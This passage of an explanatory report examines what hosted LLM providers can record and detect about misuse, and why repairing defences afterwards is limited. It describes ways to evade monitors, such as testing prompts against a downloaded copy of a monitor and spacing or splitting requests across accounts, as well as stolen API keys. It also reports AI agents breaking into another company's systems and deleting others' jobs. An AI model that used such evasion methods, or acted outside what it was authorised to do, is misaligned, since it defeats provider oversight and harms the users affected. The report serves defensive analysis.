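# What LLM API providers can observe about misuse, and why repairing defences afterwards is limited

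## Hosted models, misuse and the argument about later repair

A large language model (LLM) is a program that responds to written input with text, code or commands to other software. A business can build on an LLM without running it by having its software send requests over the internet to a provider, the company that runs the model. These requests go through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format that one program uses to call another. The provider has often trained the model too, but not always. Microsoft serves OpenAI's models from its Azure cloud and states that customers' prompts and the model's answers are not available to OpenAI, so Microsoft is the company in a position to notice if somebody misuses a model there.

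Some people use hosted models to defraud, spy or break into computers. Their requests pass through the provider's machines, so the provider has a chance to see them and then change the model or the checks around it. People disagree about how much this helps. Providers need evidence of misuse to repair their defences, and some misuse is never discovered, or is discovered only after the data is gone.

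### The path of a request

Suppose a company sells a writing assistant to small shops. When a shopkeeper types a request, the company's software adds its own instructions and sends everything to the provider with the key that identifies the company's account. The provider therefore knows which company is calling, but it may not know which shopkeeper. Anthropic lets its API customers decide whether to pass on an identifier for each end user, and asks those who do to scramble it cryptographically first.

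When text reaches a model on the provider's servers, the model may refuse the request, as its developers trained it to do. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, describes this training as the "first line of defense" but not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, on the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent, still letting through about one in twelve.

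Those are left to monitors, which are systems separate from the model's trained refusals that score exchanges (a request together with its response) or whole accounts for signs of misuse. Some monitors work while the user waits, and this is called real-time blocking when they can stop a response before or during delivery. Microsoft runs its content filters as the model generates the answer. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) also describes a milder measure. When a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, flags a likely attempt to get spam or malware, the system can give Claude extra instructions that steer the reply. It stops the reply altogether only in a narrow set of cases.

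Any check that the provider runs on stored traffic after returning the model's answer is offline monitoring, which happens too late to keep that answer from the user. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the company's protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, notes that offline classifiers can outperform real-time ones because they aren't bound by the same limits on delay and computation. Offline monitoring can also assess many exchanges together. Microsoft scores how often and how severely a customer's traffic triggers its classifiers, and treats repeated jailbreak attempts as a sign of intent.

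Human reviewers are the last stage of monitoring and see little of the traffic. At Microsoft, another AI model usually re-examines a sample of the suspicious material. If the automated result is too uncertain, an authorised employee reviews it and confirms or corrects the flag. Once Microsoft has confirmed enough abuse, it emails the customer, who gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access, except in severe or recurring cases. Microsoft's reviewers can open only exchanges that the monitoring system has already flagged or tied to a suspicious pattern, so they can catch false alarms but cannot find misuse that the system missed.

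### What counts as misuse

Misuse here means deliberately using a model to cause or prepare harm that the provider's rules forbid. Other definitions are wider. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) counts any use that violates a system's "intended purpose, governing policies, or applicable laws". That would include minor cases that don't need a team of investigators, such as a student getting a shop's customer-service bot to do his homework.

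Accidents fall outside the definition of misuse. If a model tells a well-meaning nurse the wrong dose, the harm may be grave, but nobody intended it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) classes such cases as mistakes and argues that, without an adversary, ordinary safety engineering such as testing can reduce the risk drastically. Misuse is harder to prevent through testing because someone blocked by one defence can try something else.

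A model can also do harm that no user asked for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers malicious use in one chapter and malfunctions, including loss of control, in another, and OpenAI plans separately for malicious users and for a model that takes unauthorised actions by itself. In one case of the second kind, OpenAI's agents (models that work through a task in many steps with software tools) compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while running a cybersecurity evaluation. Such an incident may look much like a crime in the logs, since the model is breaking into a computer either way.

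Prompt injection does not fit this distinction neatly. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes it as an attack in which an outsider plants a harmful instruction in an email or another source that an agent will read, and the agent follows it as if its user had given the order. This is misuse because somebody meant harm, but the account that the provider would suspend belongs to an honest customer.

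### Recorded, flagged, confirmed

An exchange is recorded when the provider has stored it, flagged when a monitor has marked it as suspicious, and confirmed when a review has found it to be misuse. People who write about monitoring tend to use words like "detect" and "observe" for all three, which causes a lot of confusion.

Suppose a user asks for an email that appears to come from a bank and tells the reader to log in through a link. A jailbreak gets the model to write it. The provider stores the exchange, a classifier marks it as probable phishing, and a reviewer finds a dozen more like it from the same account. The exchange has then gone through all three states. If the customer had turned out to train bank staff to spot fraud, the reviewer would have cleared the flag and the exchange would have stopped at the second state.

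Another user asks for a program that matches faces in camera footage against a list of names. An office might want this to control who enters, but a police force might want it to track dissidents. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) warns that surveillance requests in neutral technical language, framed as coding or data analysis, may not trigger classifiers trained on openly harmful text. There is some evidence for this concern in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which includes operations that built surveillance systems to identify and monitor dissidents. If the face-matching request is misuse and no monitor flags it, the provider stores evidence of the misuse without knowing it.

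This is unflagged misuse, which differs from unrecorded misuse, where the provider has kept nothing to review. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, for up to 30 days. During that time, a better monitor or a tip from a victim could still lead investigators to the face-matching request. After that, the exchange becomes unrecorded unless an exception has preserved the log. Under zero data retention, an arrangement open to approved customers, exchanges are unrecorded from the start, subject to stated exceptions, because the provider does not keep prompts and responses after answering.

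The states also do not always come in order. For customers with an approved exemption, Microsoft switches off both human review and the storage that supports it, yet automated systems may still examine prompts and answers as they pass. These systems can flag an exchange even though no employee can check the flag against the text. Microsoft then limits the customer's access or asks the customer to turn human review back on.

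Four quantities help describe how well a monitor works. Suppose a provider handles a million exchanges in a day and 100 of them are misuse. The base rate, the share of all exchanges that are misuse, is 0.01 percent. If the monitor examines 800,000 of the million, its coverage is 80 percent. If it flags 60 of the 100, its detection rate is 60 percent, and if it also flags 5,000 of the harmless exchanges, its false-positive rate is about 0.5 percent. Even at that low rate, a reviewer who opened every flag would find misuse in only about one in 84, so the number of flags is a poor measure of the amount of misuse.

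### The argument against relying on repair

A patch is any change that a provider makes to a defence in answer to misuse or a weakness already found, from a new filter rule to withdrawal of the model. The case against leaning on patches appears in very strong words in Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*. They write of certain attackers that "providers never observe the misuse and cannot patch their defenses post-hoc". Spelled out, the reasoning needs four premises:

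1. A provider can repair a defence only against misuse it knows of.
2. It learns of misuse through a monitor, a review or an outside report.
3. Some misuse escapes all three.
4. Some misuse that the provider does find has already done its harm.

Later repair therefore cannot limit the harm from misuse that nobody found, or that had ended before anybody found it.

"Never observe" is ambiguous, though, for the attack that Aremu and colleagues have in mind. Many providers use monitors that anyone can download. An attacker runs a copy on his own computer and tries prompts until one draws a harmful answer that the copy does not flag. The provider sees none of this search, but the attacker then has to send the finished prompt to the real service, where both the prompt and the answer pass through the provider's machines. In the paper's formal set-up, the attacker wins when a response is harmful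 and the monitor does not flag it, whether or not the provider stored the exchange.

So the provider never observes the search. It does handle the misuse itself, and "observe" is true of that only if it means "flag". The same paper lists "retroactive review of successful attacks" among the benefits of monitoring, which would make no sense if successful attacks left nothing to review. (The authors' own remedy is a monitor that depends on a secret key, so that a copy no longer predicts the original.)

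The ambiguity probably does not defeat the argument. The third premise requires only that the provider fails to discover some misuse, and a discoverable exchange can sit in a log for a month because nobody has a reason to open it. When an attack has evaded the monitor, that reason has to come from another source. Anthropic compares outside threat data with its internal systems and watches hacker forums, partly to find patterns that its existing detection "might miss". This makes undiscovered misuse less likely but probably does not eliminate it.

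The fourth premise is the easiest to support. Stolen data cannot be recalled, as Pramod and colleagues point out, and thieves can act quickly. In one operation that Anthropic disrupted, the intruders broke into a business software firm and were copying its data in bulk within hours.

The first premise is too strong. A provider can look for weaknesses and repair them before any criminal has used them. Anthropic pays outside testers between $1,500 and $26,000 for jailbreaks that work across a range of weapons questions, and OpenAI runs automated attacks against its own models. A filter rule written for one jailbreak may also stop another that nobody has reported. A weaker version of the premise is still true. The provider needs an example of the weakness, but the example doesn't have to come from a crime. Except by luck, the provider can't stop misuse that exploits a weakness neither testers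 nor investigators have found.

### The case for watching and repairing

A patch cannot help a company whose data has already been taken, but it may protect the next one. Because the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider can apply a new classifier or a stricter rule to every customer without anyone installing anything. It can also close an account or withdraw the model. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot control other people's copies in this way. Anthropic reports that in each of its published cases it disrupted the activity and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. These cases cannot show what share of misuse ends this way, because they include only misuse that Anthropic found, and Anthropic says they are the most notable cases, not typical ones.

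The best defence of repair comes from the Anthropic report on weapons safeguards and is about timing. Anthropic expects that a person with a basic science background would need substantial help from a model to build such a weapon, with dozens of queries over weeks, if not months. A jailbreak would have to keep working for that whole period, but adjusting the classifiers can often block it in one to ten days. If Anthropic learns of the jailbreak early, from a tester, an offline monitor or a contractor who reads the black markets, the would-be attacker loses the model's help with most of the work still to do.

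That is a serious reply, and it doesn't depend on monitors catching everything. It does depend on the provider learning of the jailbreak soon, because any delay before discovery adds to the ten days. The vulnerability must also be one that adjusting a classifier can fix. For attacks that expose a fundamental flaw, Anthropic allows weeks to months, about as long as the project it hopes to interrupt. Finally, the attacker must continue to need the model. Anthropic concedes that its protection is lower where a small amount of guidance is enough, and that somebody might draw up a useful plan quickly and then carry it out without any model. It thinks this is less likely than the slow route, but says it is not in a position to be confident.

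## What a provider records and how long it keeps it

A provider needs several weeks of records to interrupt a weapons project that lasts that long, and it may not have them. What is kept, and for how long, depends on the model, the customer's contract and the company whose servers handled the request. Since June 2026, Anthropic and its business customers have been arguing publicly over how much of the customers' text the company should keep.

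### What the servers can capture

The prompt and the response are the most direct evidence of misuse because they show what the user wanted and whether the model provided it. A prompt is usually longer than the user's latest message. The model retains nothing between requests, so the customer's software typically resends the whole conversation each time, along with the customer's own instructions. Even a provider that stores nothing can therefore read the current conversation up to that point, but it cannot read the conversation the same user had yesterday.

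Agents can leave stronger evidence of misuse than chats do. To run a command or open a file, a model writes a tool call, a structured request for another program to act, and the result comes back as part of the next prompt. A chat about breaking into servers proves little about whether anyone tried, but a tool call that logs in to a server with a stolen password, followed by a list of the files inside, is close to proof.

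How much of this the provider sees depends on where the tool runs. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes the tools that run commands and edit text files as "client-side", meaning that they run on the customer's machine and the customer's software controls what is sent back. Anthropic's code execution tool runs in containers, which are isolated workspaces, and the company keeps container data for up to 30 days.

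While a model reads and writes, it computes activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model. The paper on Gemini probes is about monitors that examine these as the model runs, but providers have less reason to store them. OpenAI may keep some numbers of this kind for up to 24 hours on the machine that computed them, and Anthropic holds its equivalent briefly in memory. Both do this to avoid repeating computation when a customer resends a long prompt. An investigator who has the stored text can usually recompute the activations by running it through the same model again, so losing the text matters much more than losing the activations.

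Providers also record information other than the prompts and responses. OpenAI calls account details, billing information, usage statistics and other metadata that contain no customer content "system data". Such records are useful mainly for connecting one exchange to another. Two accounts that pay with the same card may belong to one person. So may two that connect from the same network address, although an office or a university can put thousands of people behind a single address. Timing and volume can show that a program is sending the prompts, since nobody types 300 nearly identical ones in an hour. If a company's key has only ever been busy in office hours and now runs all night, it may have been stolen.

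Zero data retention applies to customer content, so it does not normally remove system data, which contains none. OpenAI could therefore know that an account sent 40,000 requests in one night without knowing what they were about.

### Who holds the records

When a customer calls a developer's own API, the company that trained the model holds all of these records. On cloud platforms, the company that processes the data varies by product, and the product names give little indication of which company it is. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Anthropic's Claude models through two products. Anthropic processes the data for Claude Platform on AWS, while AWS processes it for Amazon Bedrock. Google Cloud has one version of Claude that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages. In Microsoft's Foundry, Anthropic processes the data for Claude, while Microsoft handles the traffic of OpenAI's models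 on Azure.

On Bedrock, a model developer has no access to logs, prompts or answers, because AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter. Claude Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic's most capable class, became an exception in June 2026. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), customers could use the model only under a setting that shared their prompts and outputs with Anthropic for 30 days. AWS told customers at the launch that Anthropic also required human review. Under Anthropic's current terms, the stored text stays in AWS's environment.

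A criminal can split his work between providers. If he does half of it through Anthropic's API and half through Amazon Bedrock, each company has only half the history and no obvious reason to ask the other for the rest.

Providers tend to know more about people who use the providers' own applications. Anthropic already kept inputs and outputs from its consumer plans before the dispute began. For some business users of Claude Code, its coding agent, employers can retrieve transcripts through a compliance service, and these transcripts are kept for six years by default.

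When another company builds a product on the API, like the writing assistant for small shops, that company may keep its own logs, and it knows which shopkeeper typed what. If OpenAI has agreed not to log a customer's text, it makes that customer responsible for its users' conduct. The company that knows the most about misuse may then be a small business with no monitoring system and nobody to read alerts.

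The developer of an openly released model may see nothing of how it is used, because whoever hosts the model decides what to record. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS keeps traffic to OpenAI's models on Bedrock for up to 30 days if its classifiers flag it. This rule exempts the gpt-oss models, whose weights OpenAI has published. Someone who runs one of those models on their own computer has the only log, if there is one, and can delete it at any time.

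### How long the text stays

The periods below apply to text that providers keep in order to detect abuse.

| Service | Text kept | Zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Exchanges, up to 30 days by default | With OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic API, most models | No conversation content by default; flagged exchanges, up to two years | On request |
| Anthropic API, most capable models | All exchanges, 30 days; flagged exchanges, up to two years | Only if Anthropic expressly authorises it |
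| Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI's closed models | Flagged exchanges, up to 30 days | Eligible customers may apply |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All exchanges, up to 30 days | Only by exemption |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic's most capable models | All exchanges, 30 days, in Google's environment | Only by exemption |
| Microsoft Azure, OpenAI's models | Prompts, up to 30 days | With an approved exemption |

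According to Anthropic's documentation, the API does not retain conversation content by default, except for the most capable models. However, the settings page offers 30-day retention under the name "Standard data retention", which makes it a little unclear what the default is.

Providers can also keep text because a feature needs it. OpenAI keeps the contents of its conversations feature until the customer deletes them, and Anthropic keeps batch jobs, which process many requests together, for 29 days. Anthropic lets zero-retention customers use such features, but its zero-retention arrangement does not cover the data involved, so an investigator may still find some of these customers' text.

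Zero data retention has deliberate exceptions too. OpenAI scans customers' uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps any suspect image for manual review, because the law requires it to report apparent cases. Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years under any retention arrangement, or longer if the law requires it.

OpenAI can also withdraw a particular customer's right to zero retention on a model if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep the exchanges that its classifiers flag and let people read them. It must first notify the customer in writing, which is sensible if the suspect is one employee among thousands but alerts the suspect if it is the customer.

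Most of these exceptions are triggered by a flag. Under zero retention, a provider can save an exchange that its classifiers flag in real time, but it loses any exchange they miss. If a victim reported the misuse a week later, the provider would no longer have that exchange to review.

A provider may store text but restrict employees' access to it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that by default no employee can read the conversations the company keeps from its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled procedure, for example after an automated flag, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. A version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* from April 2026 ruled out human review. AWS now reserves the right to store or review text in limited circumstances.

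### Misuse that appears only across requests

A monitor that checks one exchange at a time can miss a pattern in which every exchange is harmless. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak in which a user sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Any one variation may look like clumsy phrasing unless the provider sees it alongside the hundreds of others from the same account.

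In OpenAI's example, in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect. System administrators ask both questions all the time, but the combination might help OpenAI spot an attack.

*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically that judging items one at a time is inherently limited, because an attacker can get harmful help through items that are each harmless.

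Agents make the problem worse because they can divide the work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Monitoring a single session would have revealed only a fragment of the attack.

A provider can compare today's request with last week's only if it has kept some record of last week's. Stored text also lets a provider search past traffic again after finding a fault in its monitors. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of a long report by Anthropic, describes such a fault. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests were switched off for about 50,000 people whom outside vendors employed to give feedback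 on the models. These people produced around 133 million exchanges. The same fault stopped the system from logging flags, so no reviewer was alerted to the traffic that should have been flagged.

Anthropic still had transcripts and used another of its models to review them. The model flagged 62 exchanges, not counting those by people testing the defences, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in the 62. This is reassuring only to the extent that the model was good at detecting misuse. If Anthropic had deleted everything after 30 days, it could have checked only about one of the eleven months.

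The same report describes a case in which an Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company did not log, gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computer cluster. The agent started several others, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that it meant to delete only its own jobs and deleted the others by mistake, but can't confirm this without a record. This was an accident, not misuse, but someone investigating misuse would have the same problem.

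### Ten requests in three weeks

In this invented case, a man wants to trick a building firm into paying its steel supplier's invoices into his own bank account. He has one API account and starts a new conversation for each request. The following table lists his requests, and its two right-hand columns give the number of them, including the current one, that a monitor can compare.

| Day | Request | With one day's history | With 30 days' history |
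|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarise the building firm's annual report | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | List its suppliers from press releases | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Explain who approves invoices in such a firm | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | Explain what a purchase order number is | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | Proofread a letter from the steel supplier | 2 | 5 |
| 10 | Write a notice that a company has changed banks | 1 | 6 |
| 13 | Lay out an invoice for steel beams | 1 | 7 |
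| 16 | Summarise a conference programme that names the firm's finance director | 1 | 8 |
| 19 | Make the bank notice shorter and more formal | 1 | 9 |
| 21 | Write a friendly reminder about an unpaid invoice | 1 | 10 |

With no history, the monitor passes all ten, which is the right decision. Companies sometimes change banks, and a classifier that blocked every notice of a change would anger thousands of honest businesses and catch very few thieves.

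Keeping one day's history adds almost nothing. The monitor sees two requests together only on days 1 and 7, and a single request on every other day. The day 1 pair looks like a salesman's research, and the day 7 pair looks like a new clerk learning the job.

Now suppose the monitor covers 30 days and flags an account once six related requests fit a known pattern of fraud. (The number six is invented, like the rest of the example.) The sixth arrives on day 10, with the notice about the bank. A reviewer who opened the file would find research on one firm, questions about how it approves payments, a letter in its supplier's style and then new bank details. That would be enough reason to question the customer, 11 days before the reminder.

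The longer history gives the provider a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove misuse. An honest salesman at the steel supplier, or somebody preparing a course on invoice fraud, could send the same ten requests, so the provider will also look at some innocent people.

The thief can also slow down. If he spaces the same ten requests evenly over three months, any 30-day period will contain only three or four of them, and the count never reaches six. Splitting the requests evenly between two accounts would have the same effect. The monitor also has to link the requests to each other, which is difficult if they arrive under a key that a company shares among thousands of users.

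A provider could delete the text and keep only a suspicion score for each exchange. This works for somebody who keeps asking for slightly suspicious things, because the scores add up. It fails in the invoice case because each of the ten requests scores close to zero, and the scores don't record the connection between the supplier's letter and the bank notice. The provider could instead keep fuller notes, such as the names of the firms in each prompt, but it would then hold a list of its customer's business contacts, the kind of information that many customers want zero retention to protect.

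### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring prompts and outputs from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to be kept for 30 days, either by Anthropic or by the cloud company serving the model. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available, whereas only approved partners can use Mythos.

Anthropic calls these models and their successors Covered Models. The latest on the list in its *Covered Models* are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which joined on 9 November. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* notes that other Claude models, including the newest version of Opus, stayed under their old terms. AWS set Bedrock to reject any request to a model that requires retention if the customer's account is set to zero retention.

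Anthropic's main reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests, and that it judges these models could do more damage if misused than earlier ones. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds a reason that should appeal to customers. Some of the misuse Anthropic has seen involved credentials stolen from businesses, and a thief with a valid key is hard to recognise without watching the traffic over time. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report describes such attacks on customers' own systems and states that the company caught several of them only by looking across many requests.

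This is decent evidence that storing some history helps, although it comes from the company that wants to store it, and "several" is a vague count. It is weaker evidence for keeping data for 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argues it needs to keep data for "a meaningful period of time" but never argues that this period is 30 days. A week would have been too short to catch the invoice thief, while three months would have caught a more patient one. Without figures on how real operations are spread over time, an outsider can't tell whether 30 days is a good compromise or just what the industry was used to.

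Anthropic anticipated the reaction in the August report, writing that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

### The case against keeping the text

The simplest complaint was that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements customers already had, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* noted. A business could keep its agreement by staying on older models and doing without the best ones.

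Confidentiality was a harder problem. Jetstream Security's *AI Advisory* warned readers in law, medicine, finance and government that Anthropic would now keep their prompts on its servers for at least a month. (Under Anthropic's current terms, text sent through Bedrock or Google Cloud stays with the cloud company.) Many of these organisations must follow rules about who may see privileged legal papers, non-public financial information or reports on the safety of drugs. Anthropic promised that only a few approved reviewers could open a file, but those reviewers were still outsiders. A company that adds another holder of sensitive data may also have to notify all its customers and amend its contracts.

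The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than its purpose needs. It sets no number of days and accepts preventing fraud as a legitimate reason to process data, so keeping data for safety monitoring isn't obviously unlawful. But someone must be able to explain why the period is necessary, and Anthropic's vagueness about the 30 days doesn't help a customer who has to explain it to a regulator. The data may also concern a law firm's clients or a hospital's patients, who never chose to deal with an AI company.

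CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* also lists sovereignty among customers' requirements, meaning control over which country their data is stored in and whose law applies to it. Meeting this requirement can reduce the history available to monitors. Under OpenAI's terms, for example, a customer who wants its data stored outside the United States must first get approval for one of the arrangements that replace the ordinary abuse log.

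The legal objection to keeping text can be overstated. American health-privacy law, for instance, lets a vendor hold patient data under a suitable contract. Anthropic's service for customers who handle such data relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and does not require immediate deletion. But stored text can leak or a court can demand it, and deleting the text prevents both.

On 19 August, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero retention for its most advanced models. It did not dispute Anthropic's diagnosis. It acknowledged that its existing safety systems for zero-retention customers judged each interaction individually and that some serious risks might show only across several. Its answer was a system that leaves the text on infrastructure the customer controls, lets automated monitors look for patterns there,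 and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert.

Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced something similar, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The 30-day requirement remains, but the customer can keep the text in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reported the release of an early version in late November. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which makes occasional 15-minute scans of the stored text. If the software finds a possible attack, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic cannot open the related text. In the meantime, Anthropic has let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention for internal applications, so for those customers it has temporarily given up the stored history that it calls essential.

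Customer-held storage removes most of the confidentiality objection. It should work well when someone steals a company's key, because the company has a strong reason to investigate. It works less well if the misuse comes from the customer itself or from someone on the team that receives the alerts. Anthropic reduces this risk by limiting the option to eligible organisations, since a large bank, for example, is unlikely to be a front for hackers.

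Repair is the bigger problem. According to Help Net Security, nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company can review the stored conversations, and Anthropic does not use them to train its classifiers. Anthropic could learn that an attack had probably happened and still not know which jailbreak the attacker used. OpenAI invites customers to share the relevant text if they want to appeal or to support an investigation, but sharing is optional. A bank that has just discovered an intruder may have good legal reasons to send nothing. The provider then has an alert but no example to build a patch from.

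## What the records leave out about the user, the purpose and the result

A provider that holds the full text of an exchange may still not know who sent the request, why they sent it or what they did with the answer. Storing the text for longer helps only a little, because much of this information was never in it. Before acting on a suspicious exchange, the provider needs this information to decide whether the request was misuse, whether the account holder is responsible or is another victim, and how urgent the repair is.

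### An account is not a person

An API key is a string of characters that works for whoever has it. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes several groups that took advantage of this. One group had suspected links to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. While breaking into companies, the group stole API keys for AI models, and it used one of them for about three weeks. In that time it compromised a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a nonprofit. One member also worked on his online shop for stolen payment cards, which was disguised as a French police website.

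In another case, a lone French-speaking hacktivist (someone who breaks into computers for a political cause) spent a month attacking European political parties, news outlets and think tanks using only stolen keys. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. One break-in, at a company that runs software for political campaigns, yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacktivist's requests blended in with those of the companies that owned the keys.

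A thief using a software firm's account can blend in with the firm's own traffic. Suppose the firm sends between 35,000 and 45,000 requests on a normal day. A thief who adds 400 raises the total by about 1 percent, much less than the usual variation from day to day. The firm's engineers already ask about servers, passwords and faulty code, so the thief's questions may not look out of place. If the firm's software runs on rented cloud machines, requests may come from many network addresses anyway. The thief also benefits from the account's valid payment card and possibly years of good conduct.

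A monitor that scores whole accounts can do badly here, because the owner's harmless requests dilute the thief's. It would do better to look for a group of related requests that differ from the rest of the account's traffic. For instance, if the firm normally sends a scrambled identifier for each of its users, a batch of requests without one might be worth checking. The provider doesn't have this clue if the firm has never sent identifiers.

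Mistaking someone with a stolen key for the customer also leads to the wrong response. If the provider suspends the account, it shuts down an honest company's product. If it suspects theft, it can instead ask the customer to cancel the key, which stops the thief from using it and takes the customer an afternoon. That request would be useless or even harmful if the customer were the attacker.

Resellers cause a different problem because they put many people behind one account. Anthropic found an account, created with a randomly generated email address, that exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. It turned out to be a relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, so anyone who read its history as the work of one person would have seen misleading patterns. The ten requests in the invoice example could likewise have come from ten people with no connection to each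 other.

Some resellers also steal from their own customers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude but sent buyers' requests to a different model. Its software stole the login details of the buyers' own Anthropic accounts, and the group sold these details to other resellers. A buyer could therefore appear responsible for a stranger's attack.

The people who write the prompts may not know that they are using the provider's model. Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, of silently forwarding its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. It says that almost 300,000 requests arrived this way in one ten-day period, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic is describing a competitor's conduct, so its account deserves some caution. If it is right, Anthropic could not learn anything reliable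 from those accounts about the people who wrote the prompts.

Users who register under false names can still reveal who they are in what they write, because people who use a model for their daily work tend to tell it a lot about themselves. Anthropic traced one espionage operation to Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha, and identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in the same province. One was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at a security company.

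Even when investigators identify an account holder, they may not learn who that person or company was working for. Anthropic linked around 70 fake news websites to one account and traced it to a French digital advertising agency. The agency changed its politics depending on who was paying, and Anthropic could not confirm which clients had ordered the articles. Banning the account left those clients free to hire another contractor. Contractors can also return after a ban. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities.

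A provider can make such accounts harder to open by checking identities at sign-up, but even a perfect check would not show who holds the API key later.

### The same words for different purposes

Even if a provider knows who a user is, it may not know what the user intends to do with the output. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) uses phishing as its main example of this problem. Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or install harmful software. A phishing email might tell an employee that a project is due tomorrow and ask her to open an attachment, as many honest emails do. The email is malicious because of the attachment, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

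They make the same argument about biology, where most of the questions a weapon-maker would need to ask are ordinary ones. Similarly, someone spreading disinformation can get a model to summarise a true news story accurately and then add the misleading context himself. In each case, the model's part looks harmless to anyone who sees only the exchange.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about models that refuse, but it applies equally to a monitor that reads only the exchange, because such a monitor has no access to the attachment either. Even a monitor that detects jailbreaks much better than the model does will not help, because somebody who wants an ordinary email does not need a jailbreak.

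They allow a few exceptions. A model should refuse to produce sexual abuse material involving children because it is harmful whatever the user plans to do with it. They originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that the model does not know whether the subject consented. They added that refusing all requests for nudes is still a worthwhile trade-off, even though some are innocent.

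This concession, made in a footnote, means that a provider can sometimes block a request sensibly without knowing its purpose. The provider needs to know roughly how many people who make such requests mean harm, how bad the harm would be and how much the others would lose. Refusing all requests for nudes annoys some artists, but refusing all requests for emails would ruin the product. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two sides seem closer than their titles suggest, since both accept some refusals. They mostly disagree about how many kinds of request are like nudes and how many are like emails.

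In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues (2023) draw on computer science to argue that no filter can correctly decide in every case whether to allow an output based on its meaning. The difficulty is clearest when the output is a computer program. A checker that could always tell whether a program will ever delete a file would have to handle a program that runs a long calculation, which deletes nothing, and then deletes a file if the calculation finishes. To answer correctly, the checker would have to know whether the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

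The proof rules out only a filter that is always right, so it is a fairly weak practical objection to monitoring. Antivirus software has the same limit and still catches many viruses, because criminals rarely write programs whose behaviour depends on unsolved mathematics. A filter can also block any program it cannot assess, although this would block some harmless programs too.

The paper's other argument is harder to answer. Like the work of Davies and colleagues, it concerns users who get forbidden help in pieces that are each permitted. Comparing the pieces helps only if the monitor can link them to the same person, which resellers and stolen keys make difficult.

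Neither argument is really about purpose, though. Even a filter that could predict everything a program would do could not determine whether the user was testing his own server or breaking into someone else's. Narayanan and Kapoor's simpler argument addresses this limit more fully than the mathematics does.

### Five cases from biology

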